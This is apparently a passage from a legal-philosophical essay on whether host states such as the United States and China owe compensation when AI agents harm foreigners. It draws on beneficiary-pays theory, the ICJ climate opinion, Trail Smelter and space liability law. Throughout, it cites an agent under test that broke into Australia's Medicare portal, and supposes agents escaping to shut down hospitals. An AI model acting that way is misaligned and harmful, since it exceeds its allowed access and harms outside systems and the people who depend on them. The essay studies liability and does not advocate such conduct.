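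What counts as a gain therefore depends on what the actual world is compared with. Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, explain that Butt compares it with a world in which all dealings between the parties were just and consensual. Suppose that properly isolating its test agents would have cost a profitable developer $100 million. Skipping this added $100 million to its pre-tax profit and $21 million to its federal tax bill. On Butt's comparison, the treasury gained that $21 million from the wrong, and the country gained whatever it was worth to have the model sooner. The rest of the tax that the industry pays is not a gain from the wrong.

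Barry and Kirby also defend a broader meaning of benefit, under which a person benefits if some process puts her in a good state, even if she would have been just as well off without it. They cite the philosopher Norbert Anwander, who noted that some white businesses in South Africa claimed they would have done better without apartheid. Barry and Kirby think these businesses had special duties even if the claim was true. In the same way, the United States could not escape a debt by showing that a more careful industry would have paid just as much tax. But apartheid shaped the whole economy in which those businesses earned their money, while an unsafe test is a small part of what an AI company does. All of a host state's gains would be tainted only if the industry's ordinary way of working wronged people abroad.

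The AI case avoids one problem in the climate debate. Many people who gained from early coal burning are dead, and people alive today would probably not exist if the Industrial Revolution had gone differently, so it is hard to say that industrialization made them better off. The people who gain from frontier AI are alive now, as are the people who bear its risks.

### Whether imposing a risk is a wrong

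A criminal who uses an American AI model to shut down a hospital clearly wrongs its patients. But most people exposed to such risks have not yet suffered a loss. A developer has put them in some danger without asking, but it is not obvious that anyone has wronged them. If nobody has, they have no claim under the beneficiary-pays principle.

One answer is that there is no relevant wrong until someone suffers harm. This is the natural reading of Butt, who defines victims of injustice as people whom others have wronged and harmed. On that view, the principle supports compensation after a loss but not compensation for risk alone. The result also depends heavily on luck. If two developers run the same careless test, and one developer's agent finds a locked server while the other's finds the Medicare portal, only the second developer has created a victim.

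The exposure itself might also count as a harm. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone takes away safe options she would otherwise have had. A hospital in Lagos that can no longer safely keep its records online has lost something even if no agent ever attacks it. However, a motorist also imposes a small risk on every pedestrian she passes, without wronging them. This view therefore needs a threshold above which imposing a risk is a wrong, and nobody has measured the risk from frontier AI well enough to say whether it exceeds one.

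A person can also be wronged without being made worse off. *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (Barry and Wiens, 2014) covers violations of rights that leave the victim's welfare unchanged. *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?* (Bazargan-Forward, 2020) gives the example of a man who ignores no-trespassing signs and cuts across someone's meadow to catch a bus, doing no noticeable damage. OpenAI's agent did something similar when it got into the Medicare portal, created a small test file and read it back. That is a wrong to Australia, or very close to one, even if it caused no loss.

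Exposure without any intrusion is harder to describe in this way, because it requires a right not to be endangered without one's consent. If that right were absolute, one person in Lagos could forbid every airline to fly over her. A right against unreasonable risks is more sensible, but then the foreign population has to show that the developer took too little care, for example by testing an agent without the usual safeguards. This weakens the argument from benefit, since much of its appeal was that it avoided arguments about care, though the population would still not have to show that the American government was careless.

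The developer might say that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Barry and Kirby discuss a similar excuse using the case of two villages on a river. For many years the upstream village catches fish and stores them in snow, and neither village can know that the fish could run out. When the downstream village goes hungry, the upstream villagers are not to blame, but Barry and Kirby think they should still share their stored fish, so excusable ignorance does not cancel the duty. Butt similarly thinks that people who gain from a loss nobody is to blame for might have some reason to help, though a weaker one than if there had been a wrong. Both suggestions concern losses that have already happened, however, so neither supports the claims of people who have so far only been at risk.

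A more workable answer develops Keating's point that an airline may fly but acts unreasonably if it leaves a householder to pay for the damage from a crash. Perhaps a developer wrongs foreigners when it runs a dangerous activity without making sure it could compensate them. On this view the host state's gain is fairly easy to identify, because a developer that saves $10 million a year by going without adequate insurance reports a higher profit and pays more tax. The view also explains how a developer can wrong people before they suffer any loss. It has two drawbacks for foreign populations. The remedy would be insurance or a state guarantee, not a payment to people who have suffered no loss, and a well-insured developer would not wrong them in this way however dangerous its work was.

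Finally, the wrong could lie in the international arrangement rather than in anything a developer does. Barry and Wiens describe a law firm whose culture keeps women from promotion. The men promoted instead may not know this, and perhaps no particular woman was entitled to any particular job. Even so, Barry and Wiens think the men owe the women something, because the men gained through a practice that violated the women's claims. Foreign populations might say that they have a claim to some protection under the rules for a dangerous technology, and that letting developers decide whether to notify their victims violates that claim. Berkey (2017), in *Benefiting from Unjust Acts and Benefiting from Injustice*, also finds no good reason to limit the principle to benefits from unjust acts.

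This argument could cover a host state's whole gain from AI. But it depends on foreigners having a claim on how another country regulates its companies, which many people would deny. It would also apply to Australia, Norway and most other rich countries, since they gain something from the same arrangement.

### Danger as an unpaid service

Suppose one of these answers is right and exposing foreigners to the risk is a wrong. The host state may still owe very little if the debt cannot exceed the victims' losses. Bazargan-Forward proposes a different measure, under which a victim is owed the cost of the damage plus the value of the service that the wrongdoer extracted from her without her consent. The wrongdoer owes the cost of the damage and the value of his own gain, while an innocent beneficiary owes the value of what she gained.

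Bazargan-Forward describes a case in which a ton of bricks blocks the way to a river. Someone who wants to reach the water moves the bricks onto another person's land, and disposing of them will cost the landowner $7,500. A woman who lives by the river, and who neither knew of the plan nor touched the bricks, can now reach the water too. On Bazargan-Forward's principle, she owes the landowner the value of that access to her, even though the wrongdoer owes the $7,500.

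This argument fits frontier AI surprisingly well. When a developer tests an agent that can reach outside networks, foreign organisations serve as an unpaid testing ground, and the host state gains if the model becomes better or arrives sooner. The state would then owe something even for a test that did no damage. The argument is weaker when it treats people who are merely at risk as providing a service. Services Australia arguably provided one, since OpenAI learned from the breach what its agent could do. A clinic that no agent approached did nothing for OpenAI, and if putting up with danger counted as a service, everyone who lives near a road would be providing one.

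Bazargan-Forward's account excludes some of the beneficiary's gains, which he calls generative. In another of his cases, a student gets into Harvard Law School only because someone bribed the admissions committee to reject a better applicant, and the student goes on to earn millions through hard work. The exclusion is presumably meant to let the student keep much of that money. A host state could make a similar argument about growth that came from its engineers' work.

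### Why those victims should be the ones to receive the money

Suppose two patients in a Lagos hospital have equally serious illnesses, one because an AI agent's attack delayed her treatment and the other because of malaria. Philosophers such as Carl Knight and Robert Huseby have asked why someone who innocently gained from the attack should help the first patient rather than the second. Neither patient is to blame for her condition, and it may seem irrelevant that the first patient's loss and the beneficiary's gain came from the same event. Knight's alternative is luck egalitarianism, the view that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. On that view, a lucky beneficiary has the same reason to help both patients.

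*Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (Duus-Otterström 2017) offers two replies, one of which concerns what the wrongdoer wanted. Ada steals $100 from Bob, whom she dislikes, and gives it to Clare because Bob cannot stand Clare. If Clare gives the money to a stranger, Ada has still succeeded in making Bob poorer, so Clare has to return it to Bob to defeat Ada's plan. This reply does not help the patient in Lagos, because no developer set out to hurt her for the benefit of the US Treasury.

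Duus-Otterström's other reply is that resources should go where they would have been without the wrong, even if the victim never owned them. In his example, Adam would have got a job if someone had not bribed the selection committee, but Sam gets it instead. Sam's alternative job pays 20% less, so he has a reason to give Adam the difference. Duus-Otterström applies the same reasoning to countries. If one country invades another and destroys its oil facilities, a third country that earns more because oil prices rise has a special reason to help the victim.

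The oil case resembles some gains from AI but not most of them. If an AI agent crippled a Nigerian software company and its customers moved to an American rival, the rival would gain money that would otherwise have gone to Nigeria. The taxes Nvidia pays, however, would not have gone to Nigeria even if AI had been safer. Duus-Otterström also claims only that the beneficiary has some extra reason to favour the victim, and he accepts that another person's greater need could outweigh it.

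Barry and Kirby use the law firm example to answer the critics, arguing that the men's gains should help the women in that firm rather than unlucky people in general. This is convincing because the women lost the opportunities that the men gained. It is less convincing when the treasury's gain and the patient's loss are merely two results of the same industry. A host state could reasonably offer to give up some of its gains but spend them on malaria. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends a version of this position, in which people give up the benefits of wrongdoing but the money goes back to society as a whole. His view supports disgorgement but doesn't give the patient a claim of her own.

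### Benefiting and contributing

Anwander argues that, apart from having to return what belongs to the victims, people owe something for contributing to a wrong rather than for benefiting from it. He was responding to Thomas Pogge, who thinks that people in rich countries take advantage of injustice when they buy cheap clothes made by badly paid workers in dangerous factories. Benefiting can still be evidence of contributing. Shoppers who benefit from cheap clothes also give the factories a reason to keep running as they do, and a host state that benefits from AI usually also subsidises the industry or shields it from regulation.

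Barry and Wiens take an intermediate position. They argue that an innocent beneficiary owes something to the victim only if, by taking and keeping the benefit, she helps to sustain the wrongful harm. If Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, John stays without his car as long as she keeps it. But suppose Bill runs from a terrorist's bomb into a café, meets Susan there, and builds a lucrative business with her. Bill and Susan would never have met without the bomb, but on this view they owe its victims nothing special, because keeping the profits does not prolong anyone's injury.

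American tax revenue is more like the profits from the café than the stolen car, because keeping it does not withhold anything that belonged to Australia. Barry and Wiens's law firm is a more promising comparison. On that model, the United States would sustain the wrong if it kept both the revenue and the rules that leave foreigners unprotected. But it would owe nothing more for the breach if OpenAI fully compensated Australia, just as Susan would owe John nothing if Bill had paid him for the car. Barry and Wiens also treat working to reform an unjust practice as an alternative to compensating its victims, so a host state might meet its duty by passing a law instead of paying.

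Haydar and Øverland (2014) argue in *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* that benefiting from a wrong creates a strong duty only in combination with other factors. As Duus-Otterström describes their view, it can matter that the wrongdoer intended to benefit the person who gained, or that he interfered with a competition that had fair rules. A developer that took a risk to keep the United States ahead of China would come close to meeting the first condition. The race between the two countries would not meet the second, because it has no agreed rules or prize.

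Barry and Wiens doubt that a wrongdoer's intention to benefit someone affects, on its own, what that person owes. In 1993 Günter Parche stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles during a match so that Steffi Graf could become the world's top player again. Barry and Wiens find it implausible that Graf then owed Seles more than other players who gained from her absence did. If they are right, the United States does not owe compensation simply because a developer acted for its sake.

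The philosopher Alexandra Couto compared the beneficiary-pays principle with strict liability in 2018. Both can make blameless people pay because of a causal connection to a harm. Strict liability applies to people who caused the harm, while the beneficiary-pays principle applies to people who gained from its cause. Critics who accept strict liability for a careful airline therefore cannot reject the beneficiary-pays principle merely because it makes innocent people pay. They need to explain why causing a harm can make someone liable when gaining from its cause cannot. The best explanation is probably that people have some control over what they cause.

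### Two pairs of countries

Suppose two equally rich countries, Arden and Brill, each have one frontier AI developer, and neither government requires developers to test agents on isolated networks. Each developer's agents break out and shut down hospitals abroad, causing $100 million of damage, and both developers go bankrupt without paying. The countries differ only in that Arden gained $900 million from letting its developer skip isolated testing, while Brill gained $20 million.

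Corvo has no developers but makes chips. Arden's developer spent much of what it saved on extra chips, and Corvo gained $900 million from the sales. Only Arden could have required the safeguard. None of the philosophers in this table considered such a case, so the entries show what their views seem to imply.

| View | Arden and Brill: equally lax, unequal gains | Arden and Corvo: equal gains, host and chip supplier |
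|---|---|---|
| The country at fault pays | Each owes $100m | Only Arden owes |
| Butt | Arden owes $100m, Brill at most $20m | Both may owe, if Corvo's sales count as an automatic effect |
| Pasternak | Both may owe the full $100m if they knew of the wrong | Corvo's debt depends on what it knew |
| Barry and Wiens | Both may owe, if their rules violated the hospitals' claims | Arden may owe, Corvo probably does not |
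| Bazargan-Forward | Arden owes up to $900m, Brill up to $20m | Both owe up to $900m |
| Goodin | Arden gives up far more than Brill, but not necessarily to the hospitals | Both give up the same |

Barry and Wiens's view favours Corvo, as another of their car cases shows. After Bill steals John's car, John has to buy another, and he happens to buy Susan's. Susan gains from the theft because it brings her a buyer, but she owes John nothing. Like Susan, Corvo sold a product at its ordinary price.

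People are likely to disagree about Arden and Brill. Those who think the two countries did the same thing will want them to pay the same, and may find it odd that Brill gets a discount because its developer failed commercially. Others will be struck that Arden keeps $800 million after paying for its hospital while Brill's victims receive a fifth of their losses. This second reaction may come partly from a suspicion that Arden was lax because it stood to gain so much. If both governments had expected to gain $900 million and Brill's developer had simply had bad luck with its product, the case for charging Arden more would seem weaker, though it wouldn't disappear.

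The principle is stronger if Arden and Brill jointly hosted a single developer whose agent did $100 million of damage to one hospital. Few people would object if Arden paid most of the bill. This case is closer to the island example, where somebody had to feed C and the only question was whether it should be A or B. Benefit may be a better basis for dividing a debt among countries already responsible for it than for creating a debt.

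Most people would probably say that Arden owes more than Corvo, even though the two countries gained the same amount. The obvious reason is that Arden could have required the safeguard. If a treaty had instead given an international agency the sole power to regulate Arden's developer, and Arden had kept only the revenue, Arden would have had the same gain as Corvo and no more control over the risk. It is hard to say why it should pay more in that case.

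## The reply that states only permit private activity

Arden's government let its developer run an unsafe test but did not run one itself, and a real host state can say the same. OpenAI's staff decided to train the agent that got into the Medicare portal, and the United States only left them free to do so.

A free society allows many things that its government does not endorse. In 2005 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published cartoons of the prophet Muhammad. Crowds later set fire to Danish diplomatic buildings in Damascus and Beirut, and several governments wanted Denmark to apologise. The prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, replied that a government could not apologise for a free newspaper. Most people in liberal democracies probably agree with him. If permitting an act made a government a party to it, the government would have a reason to censor anything that might cause trouble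 abroad. A government that had to pay for every loss its AI developers caused would want to control their research closely. And if people have a right to write software, the government is not doing developers a favour by letting them work.

This argument is a strong defence of the freedom to build models, but a weaker defence of testing an agent on a network connected to other people's computers. The cartoons led to damage only because readers chose to react violently, whereas an agent that breaks into a server does the damage itself. Free societies also supervise airlines, drug makers and banks.

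### When private conduct counts as the state's own

The core of the reply matches international law. The International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, a state is generally not responsible for what private people do. The commission cites the case of Enrico Tellini, an Italian general whom gunmen killed in Greece in 1923 while he was leading an international mission to mark the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists advising the League of Nations said that a state was responsible for such a crime only if it had neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the criminal.

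Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The test is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for funding and supporting the contras, a rebel group in Nicaragua, but refused to treat everything the rebels did as American conduct. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. OpenAI depends on the American government far less than the contras did, so contracts and tax breaks would not make its agent's conduct the government's.

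A state is also not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it owns the company. After Iran's national oil company seized American property, an international tribunal declined to treat the seizure as the state's act, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct it. By the same reasoning, a Chinese city that holds shares in Zhipu would not be responsible for the conduct of Zhipu's agents unless it had used those shares to bring that conduct about. The United Arab Emirates is more exposed. If its research institute is legally part of the government, everything the institute does counts as the state's conduct, including commercial work.

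The case would be harder if an intelligence agency hired a contractor to run an agent against a Russian network, and the agent went on to enter the hospital in Lagos. The commission would ask whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the agency had effective control of the operation that entered the hospital, the break-in would be the state's act even if the contractor ignored particular instructions. But the commission was writing about people, and nobody has settled how the test applies to software that acts without instructions.

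Under article 11, a state also answers for private conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. The militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 was not at first an act of the Iranian state, but it became one when Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided to continue it. General approval is normally not enough, so an American president who praises OpenAI does not adopt its break-ins. But the commission notes that a state can accept responsibility for conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets. The United States could therefore accept responsibility for the Medicare breach without claiming to have run the agent.

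### Responsibility for failing to regulate

Iran had broken the law even before Khomeini's decision, because it had not protected the embassy. A state can be responsible for its own failure to act without proof that the private conduct was the state's.

The ICJ applied this reasoning to climate change on 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for the emissions of private companies. In paragraph 428, the court held that states have a duty to regulate private actors and that a state is responsible for its own failure to do so. The question of attributing the companies' conduct to the state "does not arise". Paragraph 427 lists some ways a state may fail to protect the climate, including granting licences to explore for fossil fuels and subsidising them. The wrongful act is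 the state's breach of its duty to prevent significant harm, not the emissions themselves.

A host state therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it only issued a licence, because a licence is an official act and issuing it may be part of the failure. But the Court also said, in paragraph 409, that a state is not responsible simply because harm occurs. The state must have failed to take the measures within its power, so a government can still argue that it permitted the activity and regulated it properly.

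The ICJ did not explain what proper regulation of companies involves. In *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the climate lawyer Harro van Asselt contrasts this restraint with an opinion issued three weeks earlier by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The Inter-American judges called for closer supervision of companies whose activities create greater climate risks, and for laws requiring companies to check for harm throughout their supply chains. Van Asselt also notes that the licences and subsidies in the ICJ's list mainly benefit private companies. The ICJ did not treat this as a defence or ask how much the state itself had gained.

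### Applying the climate opinion to AI

The duty behind the opinion is older than climate law. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed 44 sailors. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That principle is not specific to the environment, and the 2025 opinion cites it as one of the foundations of the climate duty.

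An AI case could also be easier to prove than a climate case. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a flooded island has to work out how much of the damage any one state caused. The Court thought this was difficult but not impossible. By contrast, investigators could trace the intrusion into the Medicare portal to one agent belonging to one company, at least after the company came forward. Tracing would be much harder if a criminal had used a model that anyone can download.

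The Court's account of due diligence applies quite naturally to AI. States must do more when harm is more likely or would be more serious, and when they have greater resources. If readily available technology can reduce a risk, a state is expected to use it. For AI agents, that could mean requiring developers to test them on isolated networks. States must also look for information about the risk, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by choosing not to find out what happens inside its laboratories.

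In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reached a similar conclusion from human rights law, a few months before the ICJ's opinion. They argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate private AI developers even though nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. They cite decisions that held states responsible for dangers such as a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes, and a statement by the UN Human Rights Committee that a state can violate the right before anybody dies.

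However, the people in those cases lived in the country that had failed them. To argue that states also have duties to foreigners, Druzin and his colleagues rely partly on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court, which said that states can be responsible for serious damage abroad from activities on their territory. The United States has never ratified the convention that court applies. It also denies that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which China has signed but not ratified, protects people outside its territory. Druzin and his colleagues are also concerned with human extinction, so their argument offers little support for a claim by the owner of a hacked website.

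The ICJ's opinion is advisory, so it binds nobody, although governments and courts take such opinions seriously. The duty it describes protects the environment, which in the ordinary sense does not include a hospital's computers. The nearest equivalent for computer networks is a 2015 statement by a UN expert group, which had American and Chinese members, that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts against others online. The group called this a voluntary norm, and New Zealand's government said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that a binding duty existed. Climate law also has decades of treaties and agreed scientific reports behind it, and AI has much less of either. Finally, Nigeria could not simply take the United States or China to the ICJ. The United States gave notice in October 1985, while the Nicaragua case was pending, that it was ending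 its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and China's present government has never accepted it generally.

A claim of fault over the Medicare portal would probably fail even if the duty applied. The harm was small, and in June 2026 there was little public evidence that agents under test broke into outside systems. That changed when OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed such incidents in the following months. A host state that still lets its developers decide how to run their test networks now has a much weaker excuse, because the risk is easy to foresee.

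### From tolerating to part-owning

The leading host states all do more than permit private activity, contrary to this reply. The table places some American and Chinese acts on a scale from toleration to ownership.

| What the state does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates | In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that had made developers report safety tests | Its 2023 chatbot rules do not cover models that a company only tests internally or offers only abroad |
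| Licenses | A July 2025 order speeds up federal permits for large data centres | Companies generally register chatbots before offering them to the Chinese public |
| Promotes | The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the title "Winning the Race" | A plan of August 2025 aims for over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 |
| Buys | In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year | In February 2025 a district of Shenzhen put 70 DeepSeek-based "digital employees" to work |
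| Defends abroad | A February 2025 memorandum threatens tariffs over foreign rules and fines that target American technology companies | In February 2025 the foreign ministry criticised Australia's ban on DeepSeek on government devices |
| Part-owns | Holds shares in Intel but apparently in no frontier developer | In January 2025 state-backed investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan |

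None of these acts would make a developer's conduct the state's own under article 8. But each is an act of the state, and a court that followed the climate opinion could examine it as it would a fossil fuel subsidy.

Morally, some of these acts weaken the reply less than others. Promoting an industry does not mean endorsing its accidents, and an agency that buys ChatGPT for its clerks does not thereby endanger people in Lagos. But a government that is a large customer can influence a developer. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. A government that uses its buying power to seek fewer restrictions on a model can hardly claim that it has no way to ask for safer tests.

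The reply is weakest when a state defends its developers abroad. A landlord whose tenant keeps an aggressive dog might say that the dog is the tenant's business, but he cannot say so once he has threatened to sue the neighbour for putting up a fence. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the screws on its technology companies. The United States is entitled to oppose rules that merely protect local competitors. But when it discourages other countries from adopting safety rules, it limits their freedom to protect themselves and can no longer defend itself by appealing to freedom.

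Host states can also point to the limits they place on developers. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report the gravest incidents to the state's emergency office. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. International law treats the acts of US states as acts of the United States, so the country can cite these laws as evidence of its own diligence. For the same reason, it could not excuse a gap in regulation by saying that the matter belonged to California. The International Law Commission traces this rule back to the nineteenth century, and the ICJ applied it when it told the United States to send Arizona's governor its order against an execution.

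California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because it mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a serious loss of control over a model. The federal government has also resisted state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

On 29 September 2026, five days after Australia revealed the breach, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, signed a White House accord. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes promises of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. These could be useful, particularly if the auditor can see internal tests. But the accord is voluntary, whereas the climate opinion describes due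 diligence as a national system with legislation and an enforcement mechanism.

China has more binding rules, but they mainly protect people in China. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025 and follow rules on chatbots that imitate human companions since July 2026. The 2023 rules would not cover a Chinese company that tested an agent internally, as OpenAI did, even if the agent broke into a server in Australia.

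### If a rival would build it anyway

A host state may answer that restraint would not make foreigners safer. If the United States held its developers back, China would build the same systems, and the hospital in Lagos would face the same danger. Tran sees a tension between such rivalry and the cooperation needed to address cross-border dangers.

The argument is strongest against a demand that the United States stop building frontier models. It is much weaker against a demand for isolated test networks, because such a modest safety rule is unlikely to give China the lead. Cooperation can also reduce the risk of falling behind. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to start a dialogue on advanced AI, and the United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither arrangement obliges them to restrain their developers, but both weaken the claim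 that any restraint would have to be unilateral.

The climate opinion gives a partial legal answer. The Court held that an injured state can bring a claim against one responsible state without pursuing the others, and that a state does not escape its duty to repair damage just because other causes contributed to it. But the Court was discussing countries that had all emitted greenhouse gases. In this argument, the rival has so far done nothing, and the host state is pointing to what the rival would have done.

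A closer precedent is the ICJ's 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica. The Court found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the killings, whether or not its efforts would have succeeded. But it awarded Bosnia no financial compensation for that failure, because Bosnia had not shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had met its duty. On this reasoning, the rival argument would not prevent a finding that the United States was careless, but it could still defeat a claim for compensation.

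For this argument to succeed, the United States would have to show that this particular loss would have happened anyway. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down the Lagos hospital in March. Showing that Chinese agents would have been just as dangerous is not enough, because they might have struck a different hospital or none. The argument is stronger against payment for risk, since the patients might have faced roughly the same danger whichever country led.

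The argument that a rival would build frontier AI anyway does not defeat a claim based on benefit as easily as one based on adding to the danger. If Nigerians face the same danger whoever leads, American permission mainly means that the United States collects the gains instead of China. China can make the same argument about the United States, and if both succeeded, neither country would owe anything for a danger they had created together. Someone could accept that the United States was right to race and still think it should pay, as the French state paid Couitéas after rightly refusing to send troops.

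### Whether benefit adds anything to fault

The law of due diligence creates a dilemma for the argument from benefit, because a state's gain seems to add nothing to the claim whether or not the state took proper care. Suppose an agent from Arden shuts down the Lagos hospital and the agent's developer goes bankrupt. If Arden's government was careless, the hospital can claim on that ground, whether Arden gained $900 million or nothing. If the government took proper care, it seems merely to have let a private company work, and its gain looks as innocent as Norway's.

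One could reply that a state that gains more must take more care, but present law doesn't quite require this. The ICJ's factors for judging a state's care include the seriousness of the risk, the state of knowledge, the available technology, its cost, and the state's resources. The Court added that the duty becomes more demanding as a state develops economically, so an AI boom would raise the standard slightly, but money from oil or tourism would raise it just as much.

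People often reason the other way, that a more useful activity justifies more danger. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and his colleagues answer, argues that regulating AI now for existential risk would sacrifice certain benefits to prevent speculative harm. They reply that the standard in international law is whether precautions are cost-effective, not whether they pass a full cost-benefit test. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety for potential catastrophes of unknown probability. Their reply relies on how bad the harm could be and does not make benefit a reason for more care.

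American workplace law provides a better model. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld limits on cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. It held that the law required employers to reduce the danger as far as was feasible, and did not require the regulator to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. Under such a standard, a profitable industry has to do more than a struggling one, because it can afford more precautions without closing.

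Suppose isolated testing would cost $30 million a year and prevent foreign losses averaging $20 million. A simple cost-benefit test would not require the testing. A feasibility test would require it of Arden's developer, which gained $900 million by skipping it, but perhaps not of Brill's, which gained only $20 million. If so, Arden's government would be at fault for not requiring isolated testing and Brill's would not, although both governments did the same thing. The difference in fault would come entirely from the difference in what their developers gained.

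Saving the argument this way has two drawbacks. The feasibility test depends on what the industry can afford, not on what the treasury gains. The hospital would also have to prove from outside that Arden failed to require a feasible precaution, and much of the appeal of relying on benefit was that nobody had to do this. The law can make such a failure easier to prove. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ allowed Britain to rely on inferences because Albania alone controlled the place where the evidence was. A tribunal could go further and require a host state that profits from secret tests to show that it supervised them properly. The state's gain would be a reason for suspicion, since a government that earns more from lax rules has a motive to keep them.

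The other way out is to argue that benefit creates a duty even when the state took every reasonable care. Paragraph 409 of the climate opinion makes clear that the law of state responsibility does not currently recognise such a duty, so states would have to accept it by agreement. As a moral claim, though, it escapes the dilemma, because a government can take proper care and still do more than permit an activity. The American government encourages vaccination and regulates vaccines carefully, knowing that a few people will still suffer serious side effects. Since 1988 it has run a programme, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates many of them without proof of fault. It pays them because it knowingly promoted a risk for the public's benefit and they were harmed, not because it was wrong to encourage the vaccines.

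A careful host state that promotes AI is in a similar position, except that some of the people harmed are not part of the public that benefits. The claim for compensation is strongest against a government that has done the most to promote its developers and defend them abroad. The reply that states only permit private activity would still be a good one for a government that had merely tolerated the industry, regulated it well and collected ordinary taxes.

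Who benefits may still matter even if the debt depends on what the government did. Suppose two equally careful governments each spend $1 billion promoting the same kind of AI, with the same small danger to Lagos. One wants a military lead over its rivals, while the other funds malaria research and gives the results to Nigeria. Many people would think the first government owes the hospital more after an accident, though the two differ only in who was supposed to gain.

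## Treaties and rulings under which the state of origin pays

A careful government that promotes AI owes foreigners no compensation under the general law of state responsibility, so a duty to pay them would have to come from an agreement. Governments have made such agreements for smelter fumes, falling satellites and nuclear accidents. Each requires a state to pay for harm abroad, in some cases harm caused by a private company. But these agreements support the argument from benefit only if the state has to pay because it benefited.

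### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s a private company, Consolidated Mining and Smelting, ran one of the world's largest lead and zinc smelters at Trail in British Columbia, about 11 kilometres north of the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. The company could not buy the affected land because Washington's constitution barred foreigners from owning it. It was also unclear whether any court on either side of the border could hear the farmers' claims. The two governments eventually took over the dispute.

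In a convention of April 1935, Canada agreed to pay the United States $350,000 for damage from the smelter before 1932 and to let three arbitrators decide about later damage. The United States then claimed about $2 million more, including a sum for the violation of its sovereignty. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded $78,000 for damage from 1932 to October 1937, with $62,000 for cleared land and $16,000 for uncleared land. They awarded nothing for the violation of sovereignty because they read the convention as covering only damage from the smelter. In 1941 they found no proof of further damage and set limits on the smelter's emissions. Canada owed $428,000 in all.

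The 1941 Trail Smelter ruling is an early answer to the argument that a state is not responsible for private activity it merely permits. In a passage quoted in the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), the arbitrators held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. The United States did not have to show that Canada ran the smelter. The arbitrators also came close to imposing liability without fault. They held that the United States should receive an indemnity for future damage even if the smelter obeyed every new limit, provided that the two governments arranged how to settle such claims.

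The arbitrators based the award on the lost value of the land, not on Canada's benefit from the smelter, which brought jobs and export earnings to British Columbia. Canada would have owed the same amount if the smelter had run at a loss. The ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay most of the money and to accept the arbitrators' decision on the rest.

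### Rockets and satellites

Space law goes further than the Trail ruling. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and supervise. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies. A government may therefore permit private activity in space, but it cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that it only gave permission.

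Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, so the victim's government need not prove fault. Compensation has no upper limit. A country is a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If a SpaceX rocket took off from Texas and fell on a hospital in Lagos, the United States would owe Nigeria compensation for the full loss, however well American officials had supervised the launch. Nigeria would have to bring the claim, because the patients could not use the convention themselves. No treaty would give Nigeria a comparable claim if an AI agent from California shut down the same hospital.

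The US government passes part of this cost on to launch companies. A 1988 law requires them to insure against third-party claims, with the required coverage capped at $500 million. The government agreed to cover roughly the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation, if Congress appropriates the money. This arrangement resembles residual liability, except that a foreign government can claim directly from the US government without first pursuing the company.

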